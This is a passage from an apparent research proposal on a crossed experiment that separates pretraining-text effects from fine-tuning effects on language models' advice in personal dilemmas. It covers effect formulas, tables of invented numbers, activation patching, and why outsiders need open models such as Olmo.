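Each model would then answer 1,000 dilemmas that divide human readers. Some would be versions of the job offer with a different distance, salary or illness, and others would concern partners and friends. This range would show how far a model's lean extends beyond the original dilemma. The models would answer in ordinary prose, and people would record the verdict in each reply without knowing which model wrote it. Half the messages would end with questions like "Should I take the job?" and half with questions like "Should I turn it down?", because some models tend to answer "no" to either.

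Let p₁₂ be the share of "leave" verdicts from the model trained on corpus 1 and tuning set 2, and so on. Then

- data effect = ½[(p₁₁ − p₂₁) + (p₁₂ − p₂₂)]
- tuning effect = ½[(p₁₁ − p₁₂) + (p₂₁ − p₂₂)]
- interaction = (p₁₁ − p₁₂) − (p₂₁ − p₂₂)

The table gives three possible outcomes, all with invented numbers. The effects are in percentage points.

| Invented outcome | p₁₁ | p₁₂ | p₂₁ | p₂₂ | Data effect | Tuning effect | Interaction |
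|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text matters | 70% | 68% | 42% | 40% | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| Tuning matters | 70% | 42% | 68% | 40% | 2 | 28 | 0 |
| Each depends on the other | 80% | 50% | 50% | 48% | 16 | 16 | 28 |

In the last row, neither corpus 1 nor tuning set 1 has much effect alone, but together they produce a strong lean towards "leave". This would happen if SFT mainly amplified preferences the base model already had. The averages of 16 alone would be misleading, since they suggest two separate causes of equal size.

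Equal rates of "leave" can hide disagreement, so the researchers would also need to compare verdicts case by case. Again with invented numbers:

| Share of matching verdicts | Text matters | Tuning matters | Neither matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same corpus and tuning set, trained again | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Same corpus only | 84% | 62% | 86% |
| Same tuning set only | 62% | 84% | 86% |
| Neither in common | 60% | 60% | 85% |

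The first row shows how much models differ because of chance in training. Without it, an accidental difference between two base models could look like an effect of the text, so the researchers should repeat pretraining as well as SFT. If the models agree even when they share neither the altered text nor the tuning set, as in the last column, the cause would have to be something all four have in common, such as the rest of the corpus, the design of the network or the dilemmas themselves.

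A third tuning set could test whether the assistant character influences the advice. It would contain patient, professional replies about cooking and spreadsheets, with no personal advice. If a model trained on these replies also became reassuring about the job offer, it could not have copied that behaviour from examples of advice. The researchers could also repeat the whole experiment with comforting and challenging replies in place of "leave" and "stay", and add a preference-tuning stage.

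Patching would then help find where the difference arises inside the models. Two models tuned from the same base are similar enough for researchers to copy activations directly from one to the other. Suppose the model with tuning set 1 favours "leave" by 1 logit, and the one with tuning set 2 favours "stay" by 1. If copying the first model's activations at a middle layer into the second made the second favour "leave" by 0.6, the patch would close 80% of the 2-logit gap. As a control, the researchers would copy activations from an unrelated message, which should have little effect. For models with different bases, they would first need a crosscoder or another way to translate the activations, and a patch might then fail just because the translation was poor.

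### Why outsiders need open models

Outsiders cannot run this experiment on GPT, Claude or Gemini, because they have neither the training data nor the weights. They cannot even compare training stages. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that closed models come without a base version, so researchers can't separate the effect of post-training from the other differences between companies' models. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found consistent differences between companies' models in the moral concerns they weighed most heavily, but for this reason could not tell whether those differences arose before or after post-training.

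Patching and crosscoders need only open weights, but tracing documents also requires the training data. The Olmo models provide both, along with versions from each stage of training. Some other "base" models are less suitable because their developers mixed instructions and answers into the pretraining text. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) found that a direction for using analogies already influenced what Qwen 2.5's base models wrote, while a similar direction in Gemma 2 had an effect only after instruction tuning. Researchers who started a crossed experiment from Qwen could therefore mistake an effect of tuning examples for an effect of ordinary web text.

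Pretraining is expensive, so outsiders could probably train only small models, whose advice may be too erratic to show the agreement seen in larger ones. The companies already have large base models to test. Anthropic has compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, and could repeat the comparison on personal dilemmas. To explain why Claude and GPT agree, OpenAI would have to test its base and chat models on the same dilemmas.
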